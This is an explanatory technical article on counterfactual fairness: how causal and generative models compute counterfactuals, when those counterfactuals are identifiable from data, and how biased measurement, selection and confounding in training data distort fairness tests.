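# Counterfactual Fairness in Generative Models and the Biases of Their Training Data

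## What is counterfactual fairness, and how does a generative model compute a counterfactual?

A prediction or automated decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, such as another race or sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) named this criterion and defined it mathematically in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Many other definitions of fairness compare error or approval rates between groups. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, class counterfactual fairness as a causal notion that applies to individuals.

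Counterfactual fairness addresses the problem that machine-learning predictors learn from records of past decisions, many of which were biased. Deleting the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which a decision should not improperly depend, often fails to solve this because other variables carry the same information. An address can predict race quite accurately (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*), and a person's choice of words can reveal gender or upbringing.

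Deleting the protected attribute can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the car's colour will overcharge them.

To work out what would have happened to someone had they belonged to another group, an analyst needs a model of what causes what. Increasingly, that model is a generative one, a neural network that learns from data to produce new records, images or text. If the data are biased, the counterfactuals may be too. The bias can have three origins: the world may be biased and the model may reproduce that bias correctly, the causal model may be wrong, or the method of generation may add its own distortion.

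### Causal models and the three steps

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything relevant about the individual that the model does not record. A causal graph shows the same structure, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. As Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, an arrow only allows for a direct influence, whereas a missing arrow rules one out, so the strong assumptions are in the arrows that the analyst leaves out.

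A mediator is a variable that the sensitive attribute influences and that influences the outcome. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, illustrate both with a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Prior criminal records are a mediator between race and the score, since a biased judge may treat the same act more severely depending on the defendant's race. Birthplace is a confounder because historical segregation ties it to race, and it may also affect the score.

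A counterfactual is the value that a variable would have taken for this same individual had some other variable been different. The standard recipe, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the individual's noise terms from the recorded facts.
2. Action: replace the equation for the chosen variable with the new value.
3. Prediction: recompute the remaining variables, with the individual's noise terms unchanged.

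Suppose recorded arrests follow the equation X = U + 2A, where U is a person's own propensity and A = 1 marks a group that the police watch more closely, so its members get two extra arrests for the same conduct. Consider someone with A = 1 and X = 5. Abduction gives U = 5 − 2 = 3. Action sets A to 0, and prediction gives X = 3 + 0 = 3, so this person would have had three arrests in the other group.

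Abduction gives a single number here because the equation can be inverted, but often it gives only a range. Plečko and Bareinboim give a small model of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, a textbook case in which men were admitted more often than women. Each applicant is assigned a random number between 0 and 1. A woman chooses a science department if her number is below 0.5, and a man does if his is below 0.7. The university admits the applicant if a second random number is below 0.8 in the sciences or 0.1 in the arts and humanities.

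Now suppose a woman applied to the arts and was rejected. Her first number must be above 0.5 and her second above 0.1, but nothing else is known about them. If she had been a man, she would have had a 0.2/0.5, or 40%, chance of applying to science, and a 0.7/0.9, or about 78%, chance of admission if she did. An arts application would still have failed, so her counterfactual probability of admission is about 31%.

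### The formal criterion

Write Ŷ for the prediction, A for the sensitive attribute and X for the person's other recorded features. Let Ŷ(a) stand for the prediction that would result if A had the value a. According to Kusner and colleagues, a predictor is counterfactually fair if, for any person with features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′. Both sides start from the same facts about the same person, and only the attribute differs.

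In the arrest example, a risk score of 0.1X is counterfactually unfair because it falls from 0.5 to 0.3 when A changes from 1 to 0. A score of 0.1U stays at 0.3, so it is fair. The fair score still uses group membership. Since U = X − 2A, it equals 0.1X − 0.2A, which subtracts the effect of the extra arrests that heavier policing produced.

A variable is a descendant of the sensitive attribute A if a chain of arrows leads from A to it. Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor that uses only non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair, because changing A does not change the non-descendants or any function of them. The noise terms are also non-descendants, so a score built on U is counterfactually fair. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a predictor can use descendants and still be fair if their dependence on A cancels out, as it does in 0.1X − 0.2A.

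Ordinary regression sometimes produces this cancellation on its own. In a linear version of the red-car story, regressing accidents on car colour alone gives an unfair prediction, but adding race to the regression makes the prediction a multiple of the driver's aggressiveness, which is fair. The cancellation fails when the feature itself affects the outcome. If neighbourhood influences arrests because the police patrol some neighbourhoods more, a regression on neighbourhood and race gives a prediction that still contains a term in race and is therefore unfair.

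Counterfactual fairness does not require accuracy, so a predictor that gives everyone the same score satisfies it, but even a perfectly accurate predictor can violate it. Suppose that prejudiced employers keep qualified members of one group out of work, and some of those members default on loans as a result. A perfect forecast of default then depends on group membership.

The definition must also hold for each individual. Loftus and colleagues give an example of a predictor that would give half the population a yes only as members of group 1, and the other half a yes only as members of group 0. Half of either group gets a yes, so the attribute has no effect on average, and the predictor would satisfy a criterion that compared only averages. But every person's decision would flip if their group changed.

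### What fairness cost in the law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the idea on a Law School Admission Council survey of 163 US law schools. The data cover 21,790 students and include race, sex, entrance-exam score (LSAT), earlier grade-point average (GPA) and average grade in the first year of law school. The task was to predict the first-year grade. The researchers believed that race and sex affected all three academic measures, which left no non-descendants among the recorded features, so they had to infer a fairer feature from the records.

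The researchers built two predictors of a student's first-year grade. The first, Fair K, assumes that a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, is independent of race and sex and influences LSAT score, GPA and first-year grade. It estimates each student's knowledge by abduction and predicts the grade from that estimate alone. The second, Fair Add, makes a stronger assumption, that each academic measure is the sum of a contribution from race and sex and an independent remainder. The researchers predicted LSAT and GPA from race and sex, subtracted these predictions from the actual values, and used the remainders as inputs. They trained on 80% of the students and tested on the rest.

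| Predictor | Inputs | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | remainders of LSAT and GPA | 0.918 |
| Fair K | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The error is about 5% higher for Fair Add and 6% higher for Fair K than for the Full predictor. The increase looks modest, and it may overstate the real loss of accuracy. Error is measured against first-year grades, which the researchers considered biased, so a predictor that doesn't reproduce the bias is scored as less accurate.

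The researchers also tested how unfair the two ordinary predictors, Full and Unaware, were. Assuming the knowledge model was true, they generated students with their actual and with altered race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the Full predictor's output, and shifted the Unaware predictor's output somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted links from sex to test scores and grades were almost the same for men and women. These results show how the method behaves if the assumed causal model is right. The experiment was not designed to test that assumption, and other equations could fit the same records.

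### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Counterfactual fairness in its original form rules out every route by which the protected attribute could influence a prediction, but some routes may be acceptable. In Plečko and Bareinboim's model of Berkeley admissions, men are 14 percentage points more likely to be admitted, even though the admission rule does not use sex. The whole gap arises because men are 20 points more likely to choose a science department and science applicants are 70 points more likely to get in (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). The gap is smaller in the university-wide rates that Loftus and colleagues report, which are 44.3% for men and 34.6% for women.

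Researchers separate such routes by splitting a disparity into three effects. Let W stand for the mediators, and let Y(1, W(0)) be the outcome if A were 1 but the mediators kept the values they would have had if A were 0. Each effect can then be written in one line, using a slightly simplified version of the notation of Rho and colleagues.

The direct effect runs straight from the attribute to the outcome. It changes A and holds the mediators at their old values:

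DE = P(Y(1, W(0)) = y | A = a) − P(Y(0) = y | A = a)

The indirect effect runs through the mediators. It changes them as if A had changed, and leaves A itself alone:

IE = P(Y(0, W(1)) = y | A = a) − P(Y(0) = y | A = a)

The spurious effect runs through confounders. It gives both groups the same value of A and measures the difference that remains:

SE = P(Y(0) = y | A = 1) − P(Y(0) = y | A = 0)

In the Berkeley model, the direct and spurious effects are zero and the indirect effect is 0.14. In a linear model, the three effects add up to the observed disparity. In general, the indirect effect must instead be computed for the reverse change, from 1 to 0, and subtracted from the sum of the other two.

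*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) applies this accounting to Adult, a widely used set of US census records. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect was about 16 points under the assumed graph. The direct effect covers whatever does not pass through a mediator in the graph, so if the analyst leaves out a mediator, its contribution is counted in the direct effect.

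Averages can mislead in these formulas as well. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire women than men among younger applicants, and 20 points less likely to hire men than women among older ones. If the age groups are equally large, the direct effect over the whole population is exactly zero, although the company uses sex in its decisions. This is one reason the formulas above condition on A = a. Age and sex are correlated in the example, so the age groups differ in size among men alone and among women alone. The opposite effects therefore don't cancel within either sex, and the conditional effect is not zero.

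Deciding which effects are unfair is a separate judgement. Kusner and colleagues offer a path-dependent version of their criterion, in which the analyst names the unfair causal paths and lets the prediction use the others. For Berkeley, the analyst could accept the choice of department as the applicant's own. Loftus and colleagues note that the original analysts of the admissions data were less comfortable with this, because socialisation and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Researchers also disagree about spurious effects, which come from confounders. These effects do not violate counterfactual fairness, because the attribute does not cause them, but some researchers count them as discrimination. Loftus and colleagues reply that if a confounder makes a decision unfair, the analyst should treat it as a sensitive attribute too.

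### Neural networks in place of hand-written equations

An equation such as X = U + 2A can relate a few numbers, but nobody can write by hand the equation that turns age, sex and disease into a chest X-ray. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) keeps the three steps and the causal graph, which the analyst still supplies, but uses a neural network to learn each equation. A generative model whose parts serve as the equations of an SCM is called a causal generative model.

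Abduction is the difficult step because most networks cannot be run backwards. For simple variables such as age or organ volume, Pawlowski and colleagues used normalizing flows. A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible functions that turns random noise into a realistic value of the variable, given its causes. To recover an individual's noise, the program runs the chain in reverse. The equation X = U + 2A is a very simple example. It computes arrests (X) from propensity (U) for a given A, and solving it for U recovers propensity from arrests.

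Invertible networks become expensive for images, so there the researchers used a variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses the image x into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder turns z and the attributes back into an image μ(z, attributes), which is usually a little blurred. The noise then has two parts: z, which holds the broad structure, and the pixel-level detail that the decoder missed. In the version that they tested, the counterfactual image is

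x′ = x + [μ(z, new attributes) − μ(z, old attributes)]

The program decodes twice, takes the difference and adds it to the original. Fine detail that the attributes do not affect carries over untouched.

The method's first test used handwritten digits, for which the researchers had written the true equations themselves and could calculate the correct counterfactuals. Thicker strokes made a digit brighter. They asked three models what each digit would look like with thicker strokes, and measured the average pixel error:

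- A model in which neither thickness nor brightness affected the image left the image as it was, with an error of 41.6.
- A model in which both affected the image, but thickness did not affect brightness, thickened the strokes and kept the old brightness. Its error was 31.8.
- The model with the full causal graph had an error of 17.6.

The model with the missing arrow reconstructed the original images slightly better than the full model did, and was worse only at predicting brightness from thickness. How good a model's images looked therefore did not show whether its counterfactuals were right.

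Pawlowski and colleagues then applied their method to brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health database. Their graph contained age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the brain's fluid-filled cavities, the ventricles. When they raised a person's age, the ventricles grew slightly and the brain shrank, while the person's pattern of cortical folds stayed the same. These results are plausible, but there is no correct answer to compare them with. The method also assumes that the data contain every confounder and that no values are missing.

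Later work mainly improved the image step. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) replaced the simple autoencoder with a hierarchical one, which encodes the image in many layers from coarse to fine. On the digit task, a classifier recognised the requested digit in at least 99.4% of the new model's counterfactuals, compared with 83.2% to 97.9% for the older design, depending on a training setting.

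They also built a model of chest X-rays in which age, sex, race and disease affect the image, and age also affects disease. Asking the model to make a patient older can therefore add the disease, and the image changes to match. They found that a decoder can produce realistic images but respond only weakly to a changed attribute, and they corrected this with further training that rewarded visible changes.

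Diffusion models, now the leading technique for image synthesis, fit the same scheme. A diffusion model creates an image by gradually removing noise. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes the three steps. For abduction, the program runs this process in reverse to turn the real image into a noise pattern that encodes it. For action, it changes an attribute and uses the causal graph to update the attributes that depend on it. For prediction, it removes the noise again using the new attributes. The change in the image is often too faint, so developers strengthen it with a setting called guidance.

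### Causal counterfactuals, simple edits and their uses

Not everything that goes by the name "counterfactual" involves a causal model. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, found the word in medical imaging for almost any edit that alters a scan and keeps the patient recognisable. They propose to call such edits image counterfactuals, and to reserve "causal counterfactual" for the result of the three steps. They also distinguish three ways to change one variable:

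- The deterministic way holds all the other variables fixed.
- The undirected way adjusts the others according to their correlations with the changed one.
- The causal way adjusts only the variables downstream of the change.

The choice of method can reverse the result of a fairness test. For the person with five arrests and the unfair score 0.1X, a deterministic edit switches A from 1 to 0 but leaves the arrests at 5. The score stays at 0.5, so the unfair predictor passes. An undirected edit can change variables that the edited one does not affect. Age and disease are correlated in chest X-ray data, so a request to add the disease may also make the patient look older, although the disease does not cause aging. If the attribute influences no other variable in the model, the deterministic and causal methods agree, and the deterministic edit is sufficient.

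Edits to text raise the same issue. A tester who changes only the name on a job application learns how a reader or a program reacts to the name. Kusner and colleagues regard such experiments as interventions on one aspect of race, how others perceive it. The schools, jobs and addresses stay the same, including any that the applicant's race helped determine.

Developers use generated counterfactuals mainly for testing, training and explanation. To test a predictor, they give it a record or image and then the counterfactual, and check whether the output changes. For training, Ibrahim and colleagues add synthetic scans to medical datasets in which some combinations of patient and disease are rare, so that a diagnostic model is less likely to learn a misleading correlation. For explanation, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues subtract the original image from its counterfactual to show which regions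 an attribute affects, and one of their models can split that difference into direct and indirect effects at each pixel.

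## Can data alone show that a learned counterfactual is right?

All of these uses depend on the generated counterfactual being correct. Developers train a generative model until its output matches the data, but two causal models can produce identical data and still give different answers about what would have happened to a particular person. A counterfactual is identifiable if the data and the stated causal assumptions together allow only one answer.

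### Two models with the same data

Let A be a person's group and Y a yes-or-no decision, with 1 for yes. The noise term U is a fair coin flip. Another coin flip assigns people to groups, so nothing confounds A and Y. In model 1, Y = U. In model 2, Y = U for members of group 0 and Y = 1 − U for members of group 1.

| Noise | Model 1: decision in group 0 / group 1 | Model 2: decision in group 0 / group 1 |
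|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | no / no | no / yes |
| U = 1 | yes / yes | yes / no |

Half of each group gets a yes in both models. An experiment would not tell the models apart either, because half of each group would still get a yes if a researcher could assign people to groups at will.

For a person with A = 1 and Y = 1, abduction under model 1 gives U = 1, so this person would also have received a yes in group 0. Under model 2, U must be 0, and the person would have received a no. Group membership affects everybody's decision in model 2 and nobody's in model 1. Model 2 is the unfair predictor from Loftus and colleagues' example, and an auditor who has only the data cannot tell it from a perfectly fair one.

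An auditor with access to the program that makes the decisions can compute a risk score for any record, but she still has to know which record a person would have had in the other group. That depends on the equations that produced the person's arrests or grades, which are unknown.

With two groups and two outcomes, there are four types of people: always yes, always no, yes only in group 0, and yes only in group 1. Three numbers describe the shares of these types, since the fourth follows from them. The data provide only two, the rate of yes in each group, so one number remains free. In the coin example, it is the share of people whose decision depends on their group, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) includes a similar binary example, in which experiments add nothing because the experimental rates equal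 the observed ones.

*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives an example that may look less contrived than the coin example, where the effects in model 2 cancel exactly. Here the group plainly matters. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1, and let Y = U in group 1. In group 0, one model has Y = U − 1 and the other has Y = −U. In both models, the outcomes in group 0 spread evenly between −1 and 0. For a person in group 0 with Y = −0.9, the model with U − 1 gives a counterfactual of 0.1, and the model with −U gives 0.9. This person is near the bottom of group 0, but would be near the bottom of group 1 under the first model and near the top under the second.

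### The causal hierarchy

Such examples are typical. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions into three layers, which Pearl called seeing, doing and imagining. It illustrates them with a drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. In this example, doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with a symptom that only resistant people develop.

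- Seeing: 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not.
- Doing: if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive. If they gave it to no one, 40% would.
- Imagining: of the untreated patients who died, about 2% would have lived had they taken the drug.

No experiment can measure the last figure, because researchers cannot bring people who died back to life and treat them. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate it only because they had written the equations themselves.

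The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost all SCMs, data from one layer do not determine the answers at higher layers, so records alone do not determine what an intervention would do, and records and experiments together do not determine counterfactuals. "Almost all" here means roughly that a model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a related result in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* and argue that no amount of data could verify that a given case is one of the exceptions.

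The theorem concerns inference from data without causal assumptions. A causal graph adds assumptions that are often enough to answer questions about interventions and sometimes enough for counterfactuals. It does not help in the coin example. Both models fit a graph with an arrow from A to Y, because the arrow allows A to influence Y but does not require it. Removing the arrow would exclude model 2, but the analyst would then be assuming the fairness she set out to test.

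### What neural causal models add

A more powerful network can help to find out whether information is missing, but it does not supply that information. In *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022) use SCMs in which every equation is a neural network and every noise term is a random number between 0 and 1. The analyst supplies the graph, which determines each network's inputs and which variables share noise. Xia and other co-authors introduced these neural causal models in 2021 for questions about interventions.

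A causal graph can rule out counterfactuals that experiments cannot. Xia and colleagues imagine a casino with three slot machines that guesses from each customer's mood which machine they will choose, and gives that machine an average payout. Customers win 40% of the time on every machine, and would also win 40% of the time if someone assigned them machines at random. But those who chose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0. A graph in which the choice affects winning and the two have no hidden common cause implies that this rate would also be 40%. That graph is wrong for this casino, so a neural causal model built on it would get the counterfactuals wrong however much data it had.

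Xia and colleagues prove that their neural causal models obey every equality constraint that the graph places on counterfactuals. They also prove that, for any SCM with that graph, some neural causal model matches it at all three layers. The class therefore contains both of the coin models, and training on the data could produce either.

They use the same flexibility to test whether a counterfactual is identifiable. The program trains two models that must each reproduce the data. It pushes one towards the lowest possible answer to the counterfactual question and the other towards the highest. If the answers agree, the counterfactual is identifiable and the program returns that answer. For the person in the coin example, the probability of a no in group 0 would be 0 in one model and 1 in the other, so the program would report failure.

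With unlimited data, perfect training and a correct graph, this test is always right, but in practice it can err. Xia and colleagues tried two versions on 32 combinations of graph, question and available data, including questions about direct effects of the kind used in fairness analysis. The version trained by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method, did well when the answer was identifiable but often failed to detect when it was not. That is the more dangerous mistake, because an auditor would get one number when many are consistent with the data. The version trained against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated records from real ones, was more accurate on average.

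### When an invertible model gives a unique answer

Restricting the equations can make a counterfactual identifiable. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study models whose equations can be solved for the noise once the causes are known, as X = U + 2A can. This property is not sufficient, since both coin models have it. The researchers prove identifiability under three sets of further conditions, and in each case the analyst must already know the graph:

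- **No hidden confounding:** The noise is independent of the variable's causes. The variable is a single number that always rises with the noise, or always falls with it, whatever the causes are.
- **An instrument:** Hidden confounding may exist, but some other recorded quantity, called an instrument, influences the causes, is independent of the noise, and affects the variable only through the causes. The variable is again a single number that moves in one direction with the noise. The instrument must have a strong influence and take at least as many values as the causes do, and every combination of causes and noise must be possible.
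- **Recorded confounders:** Among people with the same values of certain recorded variables, the noise is independent of the causes. The outcome may have many dimensions and need not move in one direction, but the recorded variables must influence the noise strongly enough.

The instrument and recorded-confounder results also require smooth equations.

When there is no hidden confounding, the one-direction condition means that people keep their rank. Someone whose test score is at the 70th percentile of her own group would have the score at the 70th percentile of the other group. This excludes model 2 in the coin example and the model that moved a person from the bottom of one group to the top of the other. If the direction may differ between groups, two candidates remain: the same percentile and its mirror image, which here is the 30th. In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual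 Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) therefore train their predictor against whichever candidate makes it look less fair. They also list three earlier neural methods for counterfactually fair prediction whose counterfactuals are not identifiable.

The conditions are most credible where physics supports them. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested their method on simulated video streaming, where the noise is the network connection's capacity and the outcome is the speed achieved. More capacity always gives more speed, and a streaming service can remove confounding by choosing the video quality at random. On such randomised data, their method's squared error was about 4% of the error from a standard simulator that ignores how video quality affects speed.

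No comparable law applies to people. If discrimination discourages the most ambitious students more than the rest, ranks within the group change, but we can't detect this from records because nobody is observed in both groups. It is equally hard to check that the noise is independent of the group, since the noise is by definition what the records leave out. An instrument for race or sex would have to influence a person's race or sex and affect the outcome only through it. If the rate of "yes" decisions differs between the groups, a yes-or-no decision cannot meet the no-confounding conditions, because a two-valued noise term that is independent of the group would give both groups the same rate.

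### Images and other outcomes with many dimensions

An image has thousands of pixels and its noise also has many dimensions, so it is unclear what "rising with the noise" would mean. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman show that models with many-dimensional noise can fit the same data and still disagree about counterfactuals. Suppose the noise consists of two independent numbers drawn from the same bell curve. Plotted as points, it forms a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. A second model can rotate the noise for one group only and then apply the original equations. It produces exactly the same data but usually different counterfactuals between the groups. This ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, a known causal graph and no hidden confounding.

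Their practical remedy resembles the test with two neural causal models. They train one model normally, then a second that must fit the data equally well while disagreeing with the first as much as possible. In Pawlowski and colleagues' example of the thickness and brightness of handwritten digits, the second model's fit worsened as soon as it began to disagree, which confirmed that the counterfactuals were identifiable. In an artificial example with two-dimensional noise, the second model still fit well until the disagreement was about as large as the typical difference between an actual outcome and its counterfactual, so the possible error was about as large as the effect itself.

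De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, propose a condition that singles out one model. Their flow model gradually transforms each noise pattern into an image. Many pairings of noise patterns with images would reproduce the same data, so they use optimal transport to select the pairing with the smallest average squared distance between pattern and image. Under suitable conditions, only one pairing meets this criterion. That pairing also has a many-dimensional version of the one-direction property, meaning that if two noise patterns differ in some direction, the resulting images never differ in an opposing direction.

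The basic result assumes no hidden confounding, uniform noise with as many dimensions as the image, and well-behaved distributions. It also assumes that the real process follows the least-distance pairing. This last assumption removes the ambiguity, but nobody can confirm it from the images, because the other pairings would have produced the same images.

The researchers first tested the method on a task with known answers, in which the model reconstructs an ellipse from one point. Its average error was 0.8%. An earlier invertible model had failed with an error of 607%, but an ordinary flow without the transport condition reached 2.3%, so most of the improvement did not come from that condition. They then compared how well a classifier recognised race in real chest X-rays and in counterfactuals with a changed race. The gap was 8.6 percentage points for the 2023 model by De Sousa Ribeiro and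 colleagues and 0.05 points for the new one.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that such scores do not show that a counterfactual is identified. A model can display the requested race convincingly and still be wrong about what else would have differed in the patient. The transport version also did worse than the ordinary flow when they changed the disease, which they attribute either to hidden confounding or to a poor approximation of the transport. They write that earlier methods, including their own, lack an identification strategy and cannot support causal claims. The new guarantee does not extend to diffusion models in general. They describe one earlier diffusion model for counterfactuals as equivalent to an ordinary flow, which lacks the transport condition.

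### Assuming more, or reporting bounds

If a counterfactual is not identifiable, the analyst can add assumptions until only one answer remains. Kher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, train their model to keep each counterfactual as close as possible to the recorded facts. This is a reasonable way to produce plausible records, but it can bias a fairness test. In the coin example, it would favour model 1, in which changing the group changes nothing, making the test more likely to find no unfairness.

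The alternative is to report bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data and the assumptions allow. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) presents bounds as a way to learn something about a counterfactual when full identification is impossible. Suppose that a program flags 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 as high-risk, and that nothing confounds group and flag. Of 100 people, it would flag 80 if all were in group 1 and 20 if all were in group 0. At most 20 people would be flagged in both cases, so at least 60 of the 80 would lose the flag in group 0. All 80 would lose it if the 20 people flagged in group 0 were exactly the 20 not flagged in group 1. The probability that a flagged member of group 1 would not be flagged in group 0 is therefore between 75% and 100%.

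An extra assumption can narrow this range to a single value. If belonging to group 1 never prevents anyone from being flagged, the probability is exactly 75%. In the coin example, the bounds are 0 and 100%, so the data don't narrow the probability for an individual at all.

Rho and colleagues extend the idea to larger causal models and apply it to the criminal-risk score COMPAS. Their program samples many SCMs that are compatible with the data and a candidate graph, computes the fairness measure in each, and reports an interval that contains most of the results. It requires categorical variables but not linear equations, and it can combine several graphs if the analyst is unsure which is right. An auditor can report an effect without choosing one model if the whole interval lies above zero. If the interval includes zero, the direction of the effect is uncertain, even though any single model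 trained on the same records would give a definite number.

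## How does bias in the data get into the counterfactuals?

Bounds keep an analyst from settling on one model too early, but they still take the records at face value. If the records are biased, the true counterfactual can lie outside the bounds. Bias can reach a counterfactual by five routes:

- **Real discrimination:** The world treats the groups differently, and the model learns this correctly.
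- **Biased measurement:** The recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the real one.
- **Selection bias:** Who appears in the dataset depends on the variables that the analyst is studying.
- **Hidden confounding:** The data omit a common cause of the sensitive attribute and other variables.
- **A wrong causal graph:** An arrow is missing or points the wrong way.

### Discrimination that the model learns correctly

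In the arrest example, X = U + 2A, the 2 measures discrimination, since heavier policing adds two arrests for the same conduct. To score the person with five arrests fairly, the developer must subtract those two, which requires a model that has learned this number. If the developer had first "cleaned" the data until group membership seemed to have no effect, abduction would give U = 5 instead of 3. The score would then be 0.5, and the two arrests that the policing caused would count against the person.

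The same accurate model can do harm when a developer uses its output for something else. If it generates extra training records, the artificial members of group 1 also have two extra arrests each. A predictor trained on them to forecast arrests will rate group 1 as riskier, just as if it had been trained on real records. Explanations have a similar problem. A woman with five arrests might be told that she would have been rated low-risk with three. This is true, but it attributes two arrests that came from policing to her own conduct.

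Loftus and colleagues conclude that if the sensitive attribute influences an outcome, a predictor should aim to reproduce only the part of that outcome explained by variables that are not causal descendants of the attribute. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, adds that developers should choose what they predict carefully. For example, an applicant's first-year grades are a better target for a university than past admission decisions, which may be biased and were made when applicants were competing for limited places.

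A fair prediction leaves the discrimination in place. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, describes a business owner who faces prejudice in the community where the business will operate. A counterfactually fair score excludes this disadvantage, but the owner is still more likely to default. If a bank lends on the basis of the fair score, someone has to bear the extra risk. Silva suggests public or charitable funds, or tax incentives for banks, so that the borrower does not bear all of it.

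### Biased measurement

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, distinguish committing a crime from committing one that is reported and prosecuted. In their example, race affects only the reporting and prosecution. Suppose 30% of each group reoffends, but the authorities record two thirds of the reoffending in group 1 and one third in group 0. The dataset then shows reoffending rates of 20% for group 1 and 10% for group 0.

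In a generative model trained on these records, belonging to group 1 will double the chance of reoffending. This matches the records but not people's actual conduct. Nobody can detect the difference from the dataset, because it doesn't include unrecorded crimes.

A fairness correction can remove the gap between groups and still leave the predictions wrong. If the groups are equally large, a predictor that gives everyone the average recorded rate estimates the risk at 15%, half the true rate. Anthis and Veitch show that in this setting a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when it flags both groups at the same rate. They give no simple conditions under which it would also be accurate, because that depends on how crimes come to be recorded.

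*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) calls this kind of bias endemic in criminal justice uses of machine learning. Common fairness tests can miss it. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police who are quicker to decide that members of a minority have violated parole. A program that reproduced the biased records perfectly would pass two standard tests, equalised odds and calibration. Equalised odds requires that people with the same recorded outcome get the same predictions in each group. Calibration requires that people with the same prediction have the same rate of recorded violations in each group.

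### Selection bias

Loftus and colleagues also imagine police who stop people to search for drugs and find drugs more often on members of one race. Race may influence drug use, for example through poverty. Or race may have nothing to do with drug use, but the police may choose whom to stop based partly on race and partly on something related to drugs that they do not record. Race and the unrecorded factor would then be correlated among the people stopped, because the police usually had another reason to stop someone from the less targeted group. Both cases can produce the same records, but if the police searched everyone, the difference between races would remain only in the first case.

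The arrest example shows how selection can distort a counterfactual. Suppose the police stop members of group 1 on weaker grounds, and the dataset includes only people they have stopped. In the dataset, U averages 3 in group 0 but only 2 in group 1. Average arrests are therefore 3 in group 0 and 2 + 2 = 4 in group 1. A model that assumes the noise is independent of the group attributes the whole difference of 1 to group membership and learns X = U + A.

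The developer now builds a score of 0.1 times the inferred U, expecting it to be fair. For the person with A = 1 and X = 5, the two equations give:

| | True equation | Learned equation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of group 1 on arrests | 2 | 1 |
| The person's U | 3 | 4 |
| Arrests the person would have in group 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Developer's score for the actual person | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Developer's score for the counterfactual person | 0.3 | 0.4 |
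| Gap | 0.1 | 0 |

The score is unfair by 0.1, but an auditor who computes the counterfactual with the same learned model finds no gap.

The auditor would find no gap, whatever effect the model had learned. If b is the learned effect, the score is 0.1(X − bA). When the learned model changes A from 1 to 0, it also lowers X by b, so the score stays the same. The true effect is 2, so the true gap is 0.1(2 − b). Even if the model had learned no effect, making the score 0.1X and the true gap 0.2, the auditor would still find zero. Testing the score with the model used to build it therefore only confirms that the developer subtracted the effect that the model contains. More records from the same stops would not help, because b would settle at 1. The auditor needs outside information, such as data on people whom the police did not stop.

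### Why selection undermines the usual causal models

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that this problem is widespread. Almost all the counterfactual fairness models they found assume that the noise terms are independent and that nothing influences both the sensitive attribute and another variable. Together these assumptions imply a property called ignorability:

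X(a) is independent of A, for every value a.

Here X(a) stands for the features a person would have in group a. Ignorability means that if everyone belonged to group a, the people who are now in different groups would look alike on average. Random assignment guarantees this in a drug trial, but nothing comparable does for law-school applicants. Ignorability would require that the men who applied, had they been born female, would look as a group just like the women who applied, so all of them would still have gone to college and taken the LSAT. Fawkes and colleagues point out that in the 1950s most such men, had they been born female, would probably not have gone to college.

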